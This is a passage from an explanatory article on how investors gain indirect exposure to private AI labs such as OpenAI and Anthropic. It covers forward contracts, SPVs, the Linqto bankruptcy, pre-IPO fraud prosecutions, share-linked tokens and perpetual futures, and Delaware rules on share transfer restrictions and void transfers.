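Birch's biggest risk is that the shares rise and Ana refuses to deliver them. Suppose the lab lists and the shares trade at $300. Ana now owes Birch stock worth $3 million, in return for $1 million that she may already have spent. If she refuses, Birch can sue her for the shares or their value, but it has no claim against the lab, which never promised it anything.

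If Ana dies, her promise generally binds her estate, but Birch has to submit its claim to her executor before the deadline for creditors, and her heirs have as much reason to resist as she did. Birch is worse off if Ana goes bankrupt, because unless it holds security over the shares, it usually becomes one of her ordinary creditors, and a trustee can sell the shares for the benefit of all of them. If the creditors get 30 cents on the dollar and the court values Birch's claim at $3 million, Birch gets $900,000. A pledge of the shares could put Birch ahead of the other creditors, but private companies often restrict pledges too.

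Whether a consent rule covers a contract like this depends on how the company defines a transfer. If the rule covers only a change of record holder, Ana doesn't break it by signing, and by the time she delivers the shares, the company is public and the rule has probably lapsed. But Free Writings points out that some companies define transfers broadly enough to cover derivatives and changes in beneficial ownership, in which case she breaks the rule by signing. If the lab found out, it could act against Ana, with whom it has a contract.

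Forwards may also violate US securities law. A swap on a security is a contract whose payout depends on the security's price, and the law forbids selling an unregistered one to an individual who has less than $10 million invested. Forwards had escaped this rule because the parties intended to deliver actual shares. In June 2022 the SEC said that this exception does not apply if a contract restricts transfer of the shares when the forward is signed. Almost all private shares have such restrictions, which are the reason people want forwards. Silver and Brannan concluded that parties who wanted to stay safely within the guidance needed the company's waiver, a deal limited to wealthy parties, or a different product. Most employees like Ana don't meet the $10 million threshold, and a seller who regrets the deal might use the violation to try to get out of it.

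The guidance did not end the practice. Free Writings reports that SPVs have used forwards and other derivatives more often as companies have restricted direct sales to them. Some use total return swaps, in which the other side pays the change in the share price in cash and need not own any shares.

An SPV can itself buy a forward contract, which can put several parties between an investor and the company. *Scam Purpose Vehicles (SPVs)*, by OnlyCFO, gives an example based on a two-layer vehicle for the defence company Anduril. The outer vehicle took 8% of a $10 million investment. If the inner one took 5% of the remainder, as OnlyCFO assumes, $8.74 million was left to put into a forward contract. The investor then depends on two sponsors and a shareholder to meet their obligations, and on the company going public.

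### Linqto: real shares in the wrong place

Linqto is the worst failure so far among businesses built on SPVs. The online platform began selling stakes in private companies in 2020, with a minimum of $5,000. Its customers bought interests in a Delaware series LLC, with one series for each company, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Linqto filed for bankruptcy in July 2025. It had more than 13,000 customers in over 110 countries, and its holdings in 111 companies were worth more than $500 million.

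The shares existed, but new managers told the court that the LLC's founding certificate did not meet Delaware's rules for a series company, so Linqto had never properly formed the series its customers thought they had bought into. They also found no evidence that Linqto had moved the shares into the structure. Moving them would probably have broken the issuing companies' transfer restrictions, according to ElevenFlo's *Linqto* (2026), which draws on the court filings.

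This matters because a separate vehicle should keep its shares away from the sponsor's creditors. Without one, a customer who had picked a particular company might be just another creditor of Linqto. Distributing the shares to customers was also difficult. The largest holding was in Ripple, a payments company, and a lawyer told the court that giving shares to some 8,000 Ripple investors would immediately make Ripple a public company, which it did not want.

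In February 2026 the court approved Linqto's bankruptcy plan, which 95% of customers had supported, according to Orrick's *Court Approves Linqto Chapter 11 Plan with Significant Recoveries for Unsecured Creditors* (2026). Customers could choose between an interest in a fund that sells the holdings over time and shares in a listed fund that holds private stock. Some instead wanted the shares they thought they had bought in Circle, a digital-currency company that had since gone public. Linqto announced that the judge refused their request after a hearing in June 2026, calling it improper and procedurally defective. Linqto was still in bankruptcy at the time, more than a year after shutting its platform.

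In September 2026 prosecutors charged Linqto's founder, William Sarris, over an alleged $450 million scheme, and his successor as chief executive, Joseph Endoso, pleaded guilty to securities fraud and other charges. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that Anthropic was among the companies whose hard-to-value shares Sarris allegedly exploited to mislead buyers.

### Vehicles that hold nothing

If the vehicle never had any shares, its investors are left with a fraud claim against whoever took the money. Giovanni Pennetta, who managed a Manhattan investment firm, spent about six years selling interests in private companies' shares that he didn't have. PitchBook's analysts name Anduril as one of the companies. *Manager Of Investment Firm Sentenced To Four Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that Pennetta pleaded guilty in March 2026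 and was sentenced in June. The court ordered him to pay $11.9 million in restitution. How much his victims recover depends on what he has left, and he had moved much of the money into his personal bank account.

Investors can lose heavily even when the seller does buy shares, as in the even larger StraightPath case. Its three operators raised nearly $400 million for nine funds between 2017 and 2022. They promised investors no upfront fees, then resold shares to them at hidden markups. The operators and their associates misappropriated about $130 million. In May 2026 a court sentenced the three operators to 8, 10 and 11 years in prison and ordered them to repay $115 million, according to *Pre-IPO Fraudsters Sentenced To 8, 10, And 11 Years In Prison*, from the same U.S. Attorney's Office.

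The cases that involve OpenAI and xAI by name are newer, and so far they are allegations. On 30 September 2026 the SEC sued Owen Meyer, who had raised at least $18.5 million from nearly 100 investors for funds, including some meant to hold OpenAI and SpaceX shares. The SEC says he took at least $1.27 million and spent some of it at a strip club (Gerut, 2026, *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs*). He also allegedly sent investors false account statements (InvestmentNews, 2026, *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors*). On the same day the SEC and prosecutors charged the two men behind Beyond Alpha Ventures, whose marketing listed xAI and SpaceX as holdings. The SEC says their funds never held either.

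No one knows how common outright fraud is in this market. PitchBook's Stanford and colleagues called the enforcement cases the predictable result of high demand, little transparency and inexperienced buyers. Clara Vydyanath, a former head of investments at the share marketplace Hiive, told Garfinkle that there was not much fraud but "a lot of misrepresentation". She knows the market from the inside, but people who sell private shares for a living have a reason to think there is little fraud. Court cases can't show how common it is, because a vehicle that holds no shares can appear sound until someone asks it to deliver them.

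Now that Anthropic is listed, sponsors of vehicles tied to its shares will soon have fewer excuses for not handing over shares or cash as lock-ups end.

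## What are share-linked tokens, and what backs them?

Share-linked tokens are recorded on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain together and that shows which wallet holds each token. Anyone can open a wallet, and whoever has its secret key can usually send its tokens to another wallet at any time without asking the lab or a broker.

The issuer may back a share-linked token with an interest in an SPV, a promise to pay, or listed shares in a broker's custody, and what the holder gets depends on which. Crypto exchanges also offer contracts on a lab's share price with no shares behind them. Some ordinary funds offer small investors exposure to private AI companies without using a blockchain.

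### Robinhood's OpenAI tokens

On 30 June 2025, the US brokerage Robinhood announced tokens for customers in Europe that were tied to shares in OpenAI and SpaceX, which were private at the time. *OpenAI Warns Investors About Robinhood’s Crypto Token Launch* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Robinhood offered eligible users €5 worth of tokens for signing up and excluded US users because of US regulation.

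Robinhood said it backed the tokens with an interest it held in an SPV. The tokens were contracts between Robinhood and its customers, so a customer had a claim on Robinhood, Robinhood had a claim on the SPV, and only the SPV could have had a claim on OpenAI. Customers got no vote and no right to receive shares. Only Robinhood customers could get the tokens, so Robinhood had checked every holder's identity. Because OpenAI's shares had no public price, customers also depended on Robinhood to value the tokens.

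Two days after the launch, OpenAI posted that the tokens "are not OpenAI equity" and that it had neither partnered with Robinhood nor approved any transfer of its shares. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, conceded that the tokens weren't technically equity but said they gave customers exposure to OpenAI. The two statements are compatible because Robinhood had claimed only an interest in a vehicle, and such an interest can change hands without changing OpenAI's record of its shareholders. Neither statement settled whether the vehicle had acquired its shares with OpenAI's approval. Rob Hadick of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly warned that companies might cancel share sales that broke their shareholder agreements, which would leave the tokens with no backing.

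Lithuania's central bank, which supervises Robinhood's European business, then asked the company how it had structured the tokens and what it had told customers. The bank said it needed the answers before it could judge whether the tokens were legal. This is the best-known dispute over these products, and the bank does not seem to have published a conclusion.

### PreStocks: SPV interests that anyone can trade

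PreStocks, a platform on the Solana blockchain, launched in August 2025 with tokens linked to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, all private at the time. SPVs acquire shares, or other exposure to them, from existing holders, and a company in the British Virgin Islands then issues the tokens. PreStocks sells 80% of the tokens at a fixed starting price, and after that buyers and sellers set the price.

The price represents a valuation of the whole company, so a $100 token implies that the company is worth $100 billion. According to Omelchenko, in *Jupiter’s Pre-IPO Token Launch Raises Questions Over Real Ownership*, the starting price includes broker fees, management fees, carry and a 20% buffer. PreStocks advertises that it charges no management or performance fees, according to DL News' *A trader made $1.5m buying Anthropic ‘shares’ on Solana*, but the first buyers pay such fees through the starting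 price.

It is hard to find out what backs the tokens. PreStocks says they are fully backed by holding companies "directly or indirectly invested" in each lab. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, describes these as SPVs that hold actual shares. *SpaceX PreStocks (SPACEX)*, on the data site DefiLlama, instead lists the backing as share-purchase agreements. Such an agreement may be no better than Birch's unapproved contract with Ana. PreStocks won't name the holding companies. Its spokesperson told Omelchenko that the companies want confidentiality partly to avoid "potential adverse actions from issuers". This secrecy also prevents token holders from checking that the shares exist. DL News found that, as of April 2026, PreStocks had not published the outside audit reports it had promised.

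A holder can sell the tokens to another trader or ask PreStocks to redeem them for USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar. To redeem, the holder must meet a minimum size, pay a fee, pass an identity check, and set a minimum price and a deadline. PreStocks then freezes the tokens and makes a "commercially reasonable effort" to sell the assets backing them. If the sale fails, the holder gets the tokens back.

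In theory, redemption also keeps the token's price close to the value of its backing. If the token trades below that value, an approved firm can buy tokens and redeem them at a profit, which pushes the price up. If the token trades above it, the firm can have new ones issued and sell them, which pushes the price down. But PreStocks began with only a small group of approved firms, and their profit depends on how easily they can buy and sell private shares.

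Large holdings of share-linked tokens can be hard to sell near the quoted price. In April 2026, while Anthropic was private, one trader held 2,593 of the 8,227 Anthropic tokens in existence, worth about $2.4 million at the quoted price of $911. DL News simulated a sale on several exchanges, and none could take all 2,593. The best result was a sale of about 950 tokens at a 34% discount, for $572,000. The $911 price implied a valuation about 2.4 times that of Anthropic's February funding round, but most of that premium probably reflected the secondary market as a whole, which valued the company at around $1 trillion that month.

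PreStocks says it doesn't offer tokens to US investors. But DefiLlama classes access to them as permissionless, and CoinGecko's *Anthropic PreStocks* calls the Anthropic version a bearer token, meaning whoever has the wallet's key owns the token. The blockchain shows the wallet's address but not its owner's name or nationality. CoinGecko adds that the token's technical standard lets issuers attach checks to transfers, so PreStocks could restrict trading to approved wallets.

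Another issuer, Paimon, describes two tokens for the same SpaceX vehicle in *Pre-IPO SPV Tokens (pSPCX / xSPCX)*. Holders can transfer the first, which is the formal security, only to people who have passed an identity check. The second is a "shadow" of the first that anyone can transfer freely, so people can profit from the security without passing the check.

### Notes that pay out like shares

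The US investment platform Republic announced "mirror tokens" in June 2025, starting with SpaceX. A mirror token is a note, a form of debt. The investor pays Republic now, and Republic promises a later payment that depends on the share price if the company lists or someone buys it. The investor is a creditor of the issuer and owns no part of the company. If someone buys a $1,000 note and the share price doubles by the listing, the issuer owes about $2,000 before fees, whether or not it bought any shares to cover the promise. If the issuer has failed by then, the investor has to claim repayment alongside its other creditors, even if the shares have risen.

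Republic planned to sell the notes under US crowdfunding rules, which let a company raise up to $5 million a year from the general public, including unaccredited investors. The platform running the sale must identify its investors, and buyers generally can't resell for a year, except to a few groups such as accredited investors and relatives. Sacra's *Broad Access Drives Tokenized Pre-IPO Liquidity* contrasts these small investments and lock-ups with PreStocks tokens, which move freely. Republic's investment arm led an early $2.1 million funding round for PreStocks, so Republic has an interest in both approaches.

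The crypto exchange Bitget sold a similar product linked to SpaceX in 2026, before SpaceX's listing. The token depended on a debt whose issuer would pay out, in tokens or digital dollars, only after a post-listing lock-up ended, according to Value the Markets' *Bitget Launches SpaceX-Linked Token Sale on IPO Prime Platform*. SpaceX had not endorsed the product and had no obligations to its holders.

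### Perpetual futures, with no shares at all

A perpetual future is a contract between traders on the price of something, with no expiry date. One trader gains if the price rises and another gains if it falls, and the exchange holds deposits from both. Suppose a trader buys one contract on Anthropic at $90 and deposits $18. If the price rises to $105, the trader makes $15, and traders on the other side lose the same amount. If the price instead falls by $18, the trader loses the whole deposit, though the exchange normally closes the position before then.

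Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep a contract on a listed share near the share's market price. When the contract trades above that price, buyers pay sellers, which encourages people to sell. Before a listing there is no share price to follow. The exchange BitMEX therefore set these payments at zero on its SpaceX contract and valued positions at the contract's own latest price, according to its *Coming Soon* (2026). After SpaceX listed, BitMEX announced that it would value positions by a method for listed stocks and resume the payments, making them every eight hours. It would also raise the maximum position from five to 20 times a trader's deposit.

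A quote on such a contract may not be comparable with a share price. On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its IPO filing, one contract stood at $1,869, down from $1,980. EconoTimes' *Anthropic-Linked Contracts Retreat From $1,980 After IPO Filing* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not yet set a share count or a price range. Without these, nobody could convert the quote into an offer price.

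Traders in these contracts have no vote, no dividend and no claim on any share. They exit by closing the position for cash. Binance requires customers to verify their identity, while Hyperliquid, where much of the trading in Anthropic contracts took place, requires only a wallet. A lab's transfer restrictions don't apply to these contracts because no shares are transferred. Inabinet reports in *Anthropic Slams Tokenized Equity Instruments* that when OpenAI and Anthropic warned against unauthorised transfers in May 2026, PreStocks' tokens for both companies fell sharply, while Hyperliquid's Anthropic contracts fell less and soon recovered.

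### Funds that hold private shares

The most conventional product is a fund that registers with the SEC, buys stakes in private companies and sells its own shares to the public. Two listed examples are Destiny Tech100, which trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and VCX, from the investment platform Fundrise. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy their shares, and brokers check buyers' identities and handle later sales. Holders can vote on the fund's affairs, but the fund's managers deal with the labs. These funds publish their holdings and the holdings' estimated value, which is far more than PreStocks discloses.

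Listed funds of this kind issue a limited number of shares and don't buy them back on request, so their market price can move far from the value of their assets. In April 2024, a few weeks after Destiny Tech100 listed, its shares briefly traded above $100, although its assets were worth about $5 a share. Someone who bought then paid about 20 times what the holdings were worth, and could have lost money even if the fund's OpenAI shares had risen tenfold.

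The ARK Venture Fund avoids this problem by selling and buying back its own shares at its estimate of their asset value. It is an interval fund, which means it offers to buy back a limited portion of its shares at set times, in ARK's case usually 5% each quarter. If holders ask to sell 10% in one quarter, each can sell only half of what they wanted. They also depend on the managers' estimate, since most of the fund's holdings have no exchange price.

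If a fund holds its stake through an SPV or a forward contract, the fund's own investors are well documented, but the layers between the fund and the shares are as risky as they would be for any other investor.

### What happened at the listings

SpaceX's listing on 12 June 2026 was the first big test. Several crypto platforms had let customers request tokens at the offer price of $135. Token providers planned to obtain shares in the offering, keep them in custody and issue tokens against them. But investors asked for more than four times as many shares as were on offer, and the providers couldn't get enough to fill the requests.

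Bybit, Bitget Wallet and Binance Wallet gave customers none of the SpaceX tokens they had ordered, according to The Block's *Bybit, Binance, Bitget cancel tokenized SpaceX IPO allocations after share shortage* (2026). All three refunded the money and offered compensation, including an extra 10% at Bybit. Kraken partly filled its orders, and one customer who had committed $5,078 got tokens for $606.50. Buyers missed an 11% gain on their unfilled orders when the shares opened at $150. The platforms had taken orders for shares they did not yet have. Ordinary brokers also ran short of SpaceX shares, so the blockchain did not cause the shortage.

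Binance Wallet tried again at Anthropic's listing in November, offering tokens at the offer price plus a 5% fee. Customers committed $500 million, the campaign's maximum, within hours. Minutes after trading began on 19 November, Binance Wallet announced that it hadn't secured enough shares, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto platform’s plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO*. It promised to refund everyone and to divide the tokens it did have among eligible customers for free, in proportion to their commitments. Kraken had offered similar terms but told customers that it couldn't guarantee them an allocation.

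A customer whose order was filled would have paid $87.15 a share, including the fee. Anthropic opened at $111.50, so selling at once would have made a 28% profit. *Anthropic Stock Has 121,000 Holders on Solana* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the shares had fallen below the $83 offer price by 24 November, so a customer who kept the tokens would have been losing money within a week.

The perpetual futures were a better forecast. Hyperliquid's contract had traded at $90 to $100 in the week before Anthropic's listing and reached $105 that morning, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Prices $83 IPO as Crypto Equity Perps Surge* (2026). That was 27% above the offer price but only 6% below the first trade. The first trade is the more useful comparison because the company and its banks choose the offer price and can set it below what the market would pay. In seven earlier listings, similar contracts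 had missed the opening price by about 25% on average. Their accuracy also depends on when the contract price is measured. Hyperliquid's SpaceX contract stood at $183 on the morning of SpaceX's listing and fell to about $152 just before the shares opened at $150.

Neither forecast protected traders who kept their positions open. A trader who bought the Anthropic contract at $105 with a 20% deposit would have lost the whole deposit when the price fell to $84, unless the exchange had closed the position sooner.

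### How the older tokens turned into listed stock

Once a company lists, an SPV-backed token has a public price to follow, but the shares behind it may still be subject to a lock-up. The issuer PreStocks handles this by letting holders of its SpaceX token swap it on the blockchain for a token on the listed stock, adjusted for SpaceX's five-for-one share split. The swap isn't automatic, and any token not swapped by midnight UTC on 12 March 2027 will expire worthless, according to Solana Compass' *Three Tokenized SpaceX Products Now Trade on Solana*.

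DefiLlama notes that the underlying shares become available in stages over the six months after the listing, so the deadline falls about three months after the last shares should be available. A token holder who misses it loses everything, whereas an ordinary shareholder who forgets about an investment for a year still owns the shares. PreStocks may also be unable to warn a holder who bought from another trader, since it knows only the wallet's address.

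Anthropic's token has since moved to roughly the price of one listed share. DefiLlama's *Anthropic PreStocks (ANTHROPIC)* lists it at $80.94, while CoinGecko recorded prices between $64 and $72 and an all-time high of $1,408.85. The apparent fall of about 95% seems to reflect a change in scale by PreStocks. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might have to issue, so a token on the old scale would have cost about $1,500 rather than $83. The number of tokens also rose from 8,227 in April to about 52,000, which fits such a change.

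### Tokens on listed shares

Issuers can back a token much more easily once a company is public, because they can buy the shares on the exchange. Two firms launched Anthropic tokens on the first trading day. Securitize (2026), which specialises in putting securities on blockchains, made the stock available on Solana to eligible investors, including some in the United States. It issued "tokenized entitlements" through a regulated broker-dealer, according to Basis Desk's *Securitize Launches Tokenized Anthropic Stock on Solana* (2026). An entitlement is a customer's legal right to shares that a broker holds for them, so each token corresponds to a share in custody. Most people who own listed stock through a US broker have the same kind of right.

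The other firm, Ondo, launched a token called ANTon for buyers outside the United States. They can invest as little as $1, and can buy tokens from Ondo or redeem them at almost any hour, including weekends. But EconoTimes' *Ondo Plans Anthropic Share Token for Nasdaq's First Trading Day* (2026) reported that holders neither own Anthropic shares nor have a right to receive any.

Ondo's tokens are backed by shares. *Tokenized Equities on Solana*, by pineanalytics, describes the tokens as notes issued by a British Virgin Islands company, which keeps at least one share per token with regulated brokers. An outside trustee has first claim on those shares on behalf of the token holders and can use them to repay the holders if the issuer fails. An Ondo buyer therefore has a well-secured debt rather than a right to the stock itself, which a Securitize token provides.

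Three SpaceX tokens that traded side by side in June 2026 differed in much the same way. Solana Compass gave these figures for 14 June, two days after the listing:

| Token | What the holder has | How to get out | Holders | Daily trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPCX, from Backpack | A right to one share in a US broker's custody | Sell it, or move the share to an ordinary brokerage account | About 5,900 | $18.2 million |
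| SPCXx, from xStocks | A claim on a Jersey company that tracks the share price | Sell it; no delivery of shares | About 3,000 | $927,000 |
| SPACEX, from PreStocks | A claim from before the listing, backed through SPVs | Sell it, or swap it by 12 March 2027 | About 12,600 | $737,000 |

Most of the trading was in the token that holders could exchange for real shares. PreStocks' token had the most holders, probably because PreStocks had been selling it since before the listing.

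Marketing has blurred these differences. On 19 November, Solana's promoters described an Anthropic token as a historic IPO, although Anthropic's filings covered only stock on the Nasdaq (Thompson, 2026, *Solana Promotes Anthropic Token, but IPO Records Raise Questions*). Daodu counted 121,000 holders of tokenized Anthropic stock on Solana within a week, but holders on a blockchain are counted by wallet, and one person can have many wallets.

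### What regulators say

The SEC says a security is still a security when it is put on a blockchain. In January 2026 its staff divided tokens from outside issuers into two groups. Tokens in the first group represent a right to a share that someone holds in custody, as with Securitize. Those in the second only track the share's value, and may be either the issuer's own security, such as a note, or a security-based swap. Such swaps fall under the same limits on sales to ordinary investors that affect forward contracts, which helps explain why PreStocks, Ondo and xStocks all exclude US buyers.

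The SEC has also considered looser rules that would let crypto platforms trade tokenized versions of listed stocks. It postponed that plan in May 2026, according to *Latest Anthropic tokenized stock (PreStocks) (ANTHROPIC) Price Analysis*, a market note that cites Bloomberg. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, had approved perpetual futures on single stocks by November, Basis Desk reported, opening a regulated US market for a product that had developed offshore.

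European regulators allow more of these products, but in September 2025 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, warned that many tokenized stocks don't make the buyer a shareholder and that investors could misunderstand this. Robinhood sold its European tokens as derivatives, so it had to follow the rules for derivatives, including the duty to explain the product fairly. National authorities do most of the supervision, which is why the questions about Robinhood's tokens linked to a US lab came from Lithuania's regulator.

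## How do rights of first refusal and consent rules work, and is a forbidden transfer void?

Most indirect investments in a private lab begin with a shareholder whose contract limits who they can sell to. The lab needs that contract because stock is freely transferable by default. According to McCarter & English's *Delaware Law Update*, a corporation's owners also have less say over who joins them than the owners of a limited liability company (LLC) or a partnership do. A Delaware corporation that wants to choose its shareholders has to write restrictions that comply with section 202 of the state's General Corporation Law and make sure they bind each holder.

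### Where companies write their restrictions

Section 202, which appears in the Delaware Code's *Stock Transfers* subchapter, allows a company to put restrictions in its charter, in its bylaws, or in an agreement with or among its shareholders. Start-ups commonly use several of these at once:

- The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document. The company files it with the state, so outsiders can read it, and changing it normally takes a shareholder vote.
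- The bylaws are the company's internal rules. They are usually private, and the board can often change them alone. Anthropic (2026) said, while it was still private, that its bylaws restricted transfers of both its preferred and its common stock.
- Investor agreements usually contain the rights of first refusal and co-sale rights. They bind the people who sign them, typically the company, its founders and its larger investors.
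- Option and stock plans come with an agreement that employees accept in order to get their shares. It may repeat the bylaw restrictions and add a right for the company to buy the shares back.

OpenAI (2025) said that transfer restrictions cover all its equity, without naming the documents that impose them.

### A right of first refusal, worked through

Suppose Elm LLC, a vehicle whose five members put in $1 million each, offers Ana $500 a share for her 10,000 shares. Ana sends the lab a notice with Elm's name, the number of shares, the price and the payment terms. The lab has 30 days to respond. It can buy the shares itself for $5 million, or pass its right of first refusal to one of its investors, who pays Ana the same amount. In either case, Elm gets no shares.

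If nobody matches the offer within 30 days, Ana may sell to Elm on the terms in her notice. The contract gives her a limited time to close the sale, say 60 days, after which her permission lapses. If Elm cuts its price to $450, or Ana finds a different buyer, she has to send a new notice and wait again.

A right of first refusal alone doesn't let the lab veto a sale. Somebody has to buy the shares for $5 million to keep Elm out, and blocking 100 such sales would cost $500 million. OpenAI could probably afford that, since it spent about $7 billion on its August 2026 buyback, but many start-ups couldn't.

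A right of first refusal can put buyers off even if nobody uses it. Elm may spend weeks and a lot of money on lawyers for a deal that an insider can take over at the last moment. If insiders who have seen the lab's accounts decline to buy at $500, Elm also has some reason to worry that $500 is too much.

The bigger gap appears after the sale. Suppose the lab lets Elm buy, and a year later one of Elm's members, Dana, sells her fifth of the vehicle to an overseas fund for $1.5 million. Elm still holds 10,000 shares and stays on the ledger. Dana never had a contract with the lab, so she sends no notice, and the lab gets no chance to match the fund's price. All five members could sell this way, leaving the lab with a new set of beneficial owners behind the same record holder.

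While Elm still needs its approval to be recorded as a shareholder, the lab can narrow this gap by making Elm agree to treat any change in its members as a transfer of the shares. Dana's sale would then put Elm in breach of that agreement, though the lab could act only if it learned of the sale.

### Co-sale rights, consent rules and bans

A co-sale right lets investors join someone else's sale on the same terms. Suppose a founder with 600,000 shares wants to sell 10,000 to Elm, and the investors with co-sale rights hold 1.4 million shares. The investors hold 70% of the combined 2 million shares, so they can supply 7,000 of the 10,000, leaving the founder to sell 3,000. This stops a founder from cashing out ahead of the investors, but it doesn't screen the buyer, since Elm gets 10,000 shares either way.

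A consent rule is much stronger than a right of first refusal because the lab can reject Elm without paying anything. Section 202 expressly permits a company to require its consent to a transfer or its approval of the buyer. The rule can also cover transfers that a right of first refusal often exempts, such as one to the holder's own company.

Section 202 also permits a company to ban particular people or classes of people from buying or owning its shares, as long as the choice is not "manifestly unreasonable". A lab could ban competitors, SPVs or funds controlled by foreign governments. A court must treat complying with a legal requirement as a reasonable purpose for a restriction. A company may also cap how much of its stock one person or group can own.

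A ban on ownership can cover events that a rule on transfers does not. If a foreign state took over Elm, no lab shares would change hands, but Elm might then belong to a forbidden class of owners. The company could combine the ban with a duty to sell, which section 202 also allows. While it was private, Anthropic barred SPVs as a class. Neither lab mentioned nationality in its public notice about transfers.

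### When a restriction binds a particular holder

An otherwise valid transfer restriction works only against people who actually knew about it, unless the company has given proper notice. Section 202 requires the company to note the restriction conspicuously on the share certificate. Most start-ups keep their shares electronically, and for those shares another provision of the Delaware Code requires the company to send the registered owner a written or electronic notice within a reasonable time after issuing or transferring them.

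In *Henry v. Phixios Holdings*, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, held that stock restrictions didn't bind a stockholder who didn't know about them when he received his shares and never accepted them later. Phixios, a corporation, had given the stock to Henry, an employee, and the restrictions were in its stockholder agreement. Chapman and Cutler (2017) report that Phixios fired him and then tried to revoke his shares, alleging that he had competed with the company or otherwise harmed it. Because the restrictions didn't bind him, Henry was still a stockholder and could inspect the company's books, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Court Issues Opinion Offering Rare Interpretation Of Stock Transfer Restriction* (2017).

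According to Justia's summary of *Henry v. Phixios Holdings, Inc* (2017), a transfer restriction that isn't noted on the stock certificate binds a holder who had actual knowledge of it before acquiring the stock. A holder without that knowledge is bound only if they later vote for the restriction or agree to it.

A buyer of lab shares will find it harder than Henry did to claim they didn't know about the restrictions. Both labs have published warnings. These don't prove that a given buyer knew, but the buyer's own paperwork might. If an SPV's offering document discloses the risk that a transfer will be refused, that is good evidence that the sponsor knew about the restriction when it bought.

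Older shares are a more serious problem for the labs. Under section 202, a new restriction does not bind shares already issued unless their holders agreed to it or voted for it. Suppose a lab's board adopts a consent bylaw in 2024. Ana exercised her options in 2022, so if she never agreed to the bylaw, her shares are free of it. The bylaw does cover the shares of a colleague who exercises his options in 2025, because they are newly issued. A shareholder vote would solve only part of the problem, since if holders of 90% of the older shares vote in favour, the other 10% remain free of the restriction.

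A lab can try to get round this by having employees agree in their stock plans to follow later bylaws. It can also ask holders to sign an agreement when they want something, such as a place in a tender offer. Whether restrictions cover every share therefore depends on when the company issued each share and what its holder signed, and outsiders can't check either at a private company.

### What "void" means, and why a buyer cares

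A void act is one the company lacks the power or capacity to take, according to Stuhlmiller's *Void-Voidable Distinction Revisited by Delaware Court of Chancery* (2018). It never takes effect, and traditionally nobody can repair it. A voidable act is within the company's power but has a defect, such as a missing approval. It stands unless someone gets a court to set it aside, and the company can approve it later.

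Whether a sale is void or voidable matters most when the company has behaved inconsistently. Suppose a lab finds out that Ana sold shares to Elm without approval, but still puts Elm on the ledger and sends it financial reports for two years. The shares triple in value, and the lab announces that Ana owned them all along. If the sale was voidable, Elm can argue that the lab acquiesced, meaning it knew about the sale and went along with it. Elm might also invoke laches, a defence against someone who waited unreasonably long to bring a claim. Neither defence is available if the sale was void.

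Companies often write in their transfer restrictions that a forbidden sale is "void", but using that word doesn't settle whether a private contract can make a sale permanently invalid. The Delaware Supreme Court considered this question in *CompoSecure v. CardUX* (2018), a dispute over sales commissions, not share sales. CompoSecure, an LLC that made metal payment cards, had promised the marketing company CardUX a 15% commission on sales to a list of prospects. CompoSecure then won a highly profitable order from Amazon without CardUX's help, but still owed the commission.

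CompoSecure tried to avoid paying by arguing that its LLC agreement had required its board and investors to approve the contract. The agreement made unapproved acts "void and of no force or effect whatsoever". The court said that a missing approval would ordinarily make the contract voidable, but that this wording overrode the ordinary rule. If the approval requirement applied, the contract was void and no one could make it valid later. The trial court then found that the requirement didn't apply, so the "void" wording did not decide the case.

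### The founder who transferred units to his own vehicle

The rule had a much harsher effect in *XRI v. Holifield*. Gregory Holifield co-founded XRI, a water recycling LLC controlled by a group of Morgan Stanley funds. Members could not transfer their units without board approval. One exception let members transfer units to an entity they wholly owned, but only if they received nothing in return.

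In 2018 another of Holifield's companies needed a $3.5 million loan. Morgan Stanley wouldn't let him pledge his XRI units to the lender, but one of its representatives said it didn't care what he did on his own "side of the ledger". His lawyers came up with a structure in which he moved the units to Blue, an SPV he owned, and the lender got a right to any money left over from their sale. XRI's chief executive had helped with the idea and signed off on the transfer.

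XRI received the full loan papers in April 2019, and its lawyers concluded that the loan broke the LLC agreement. XRI did not act until October 2020, when it moved to take the units after Holifield's company had defaulted on a separate loan from XRI. It sent the required notice to Holifield at a building he had vacated, and sent none to Blue. If Blue owned the units, XRI had notified the wrong party, so it went to court to establish that the transfer to Blue had been void from the start. The units were worth $40 million to $50 million more than the roughly $12.3 million Holifield owed.

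In *XRI Investment Holdings LLC v. Holifield*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2022) found that Holifield had made the transfer to get the loan, so the exception didn't cover it. He also found that XRI had acquiesced to the transfer. He would have ruled for Holifield on that ground, but he held that *CompoSecure* prevented him from doing so. He urged the Supreme Court to change the rule so that only acts outside limits set by the state would be incurably void.

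The Supreme Court refused in *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings LLC*. Justice Valihura (2023) relied on Delaware's policy of giving LLC agreements the greatest possible effect, and on small-company members' interest in choosing their partners. She added that the word "void" isn't always enough, because people use it loosely. XRI's agreement was clear because it also barred the company from recording a forbidden transfer on its books or treating the buyer as the owner.

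Anthropic used similar wording in its notice, calling unapproved sales void and saying it would not record them or recognise the buyer as a stockholder. If its bylaws used the same language, they would have met the XRI standard for clarity. But Valihura's reasoning relied heavily on the special contractual freedom of LLCs, so it may not apply to Anthropic, which is a corporation.

### Do the LLC cases apply to a corporation?

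The best corporate precedent for the labs is *Southpaw Credit Opportunity Master Fund, L.P. v. Roma Restaurant Holdings, Inc*, in which Vice Chancellor Montgomery-Reeves (2018) held that shares issued in breach of a stockholders' agreement were void. In 2016 a group of investors reached 51.4% of the stock of Roma, the parent company of the Tony Roma's restaurants. The board hurriedly issued 48,500 shares to employees, which cut the group's stake to 46.9%. The agreement required each recipient to sign up to it first, which none of the employees had done, and it made any issuance without this step "null and void ab initio", or void from the start.

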